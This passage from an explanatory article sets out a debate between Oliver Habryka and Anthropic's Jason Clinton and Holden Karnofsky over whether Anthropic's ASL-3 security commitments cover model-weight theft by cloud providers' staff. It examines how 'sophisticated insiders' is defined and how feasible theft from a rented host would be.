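Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered by email that a 14 May 2025 amendment excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

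Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought "insider" could naturally include people outside the company who had authorized access, and cited a definition from CISA. He also considered the amount of harm. He was mainly worried about terrorists using models of that generation, and didn't think theft by a cloud company's management would add much to that risk.

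Habryka considered this an extreme stretch of the word. He estimated that the exclusion, on that reading, covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorized access to the weights, and thought that most of the people excluded worked at Anthropic.

The documents fit Habryka's reading of "insider" better than Karnofsky's. The policy defines the term in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the amendment by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft, without mentioning providers' staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives Karnofsky a little support. A commenter who searched it found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", which allows for other insiders, though nearly all its discussion of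 insiders concerned employees.

The disagreement then narrowed when Karnofsky explained that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorized access to the weights, although the policy refers to access to *systems that process* weights. Even after asking colleagues, Karnofsky didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way. The difference matters in a data centre, where a technician may be allowed to service a server but not to access a customer's weights.

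On Karnofsky's reading, that technician is in scope, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against theft by people in that position. Karnofsky had the impression that it was, but didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its providers' controls. Habryka replied that many senior people at the providers could probably still take the weights.

How difficult it would be to steal model weights from a rented host probably varies between deployments. If a service doesn't use confidential computing, Habryka's view that this could be done "without too much difficulty" is plausible for anyone who can administer the host. AWS's restrictions on staff access would make such a theft harder, but an executive could try to have the system changed. With confidential computing, a thief would need to exploit a flaw or carry out a physical attack, so Habryka's view seems too strong.

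Anthropic's policy required it to document how its models met the standard in a partner's environment, but outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing that documentation. Habryka had suggested adding an explicit exception for large providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly, and Karnofsky had promised to push for clarification. In the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, but didn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff could be among them.
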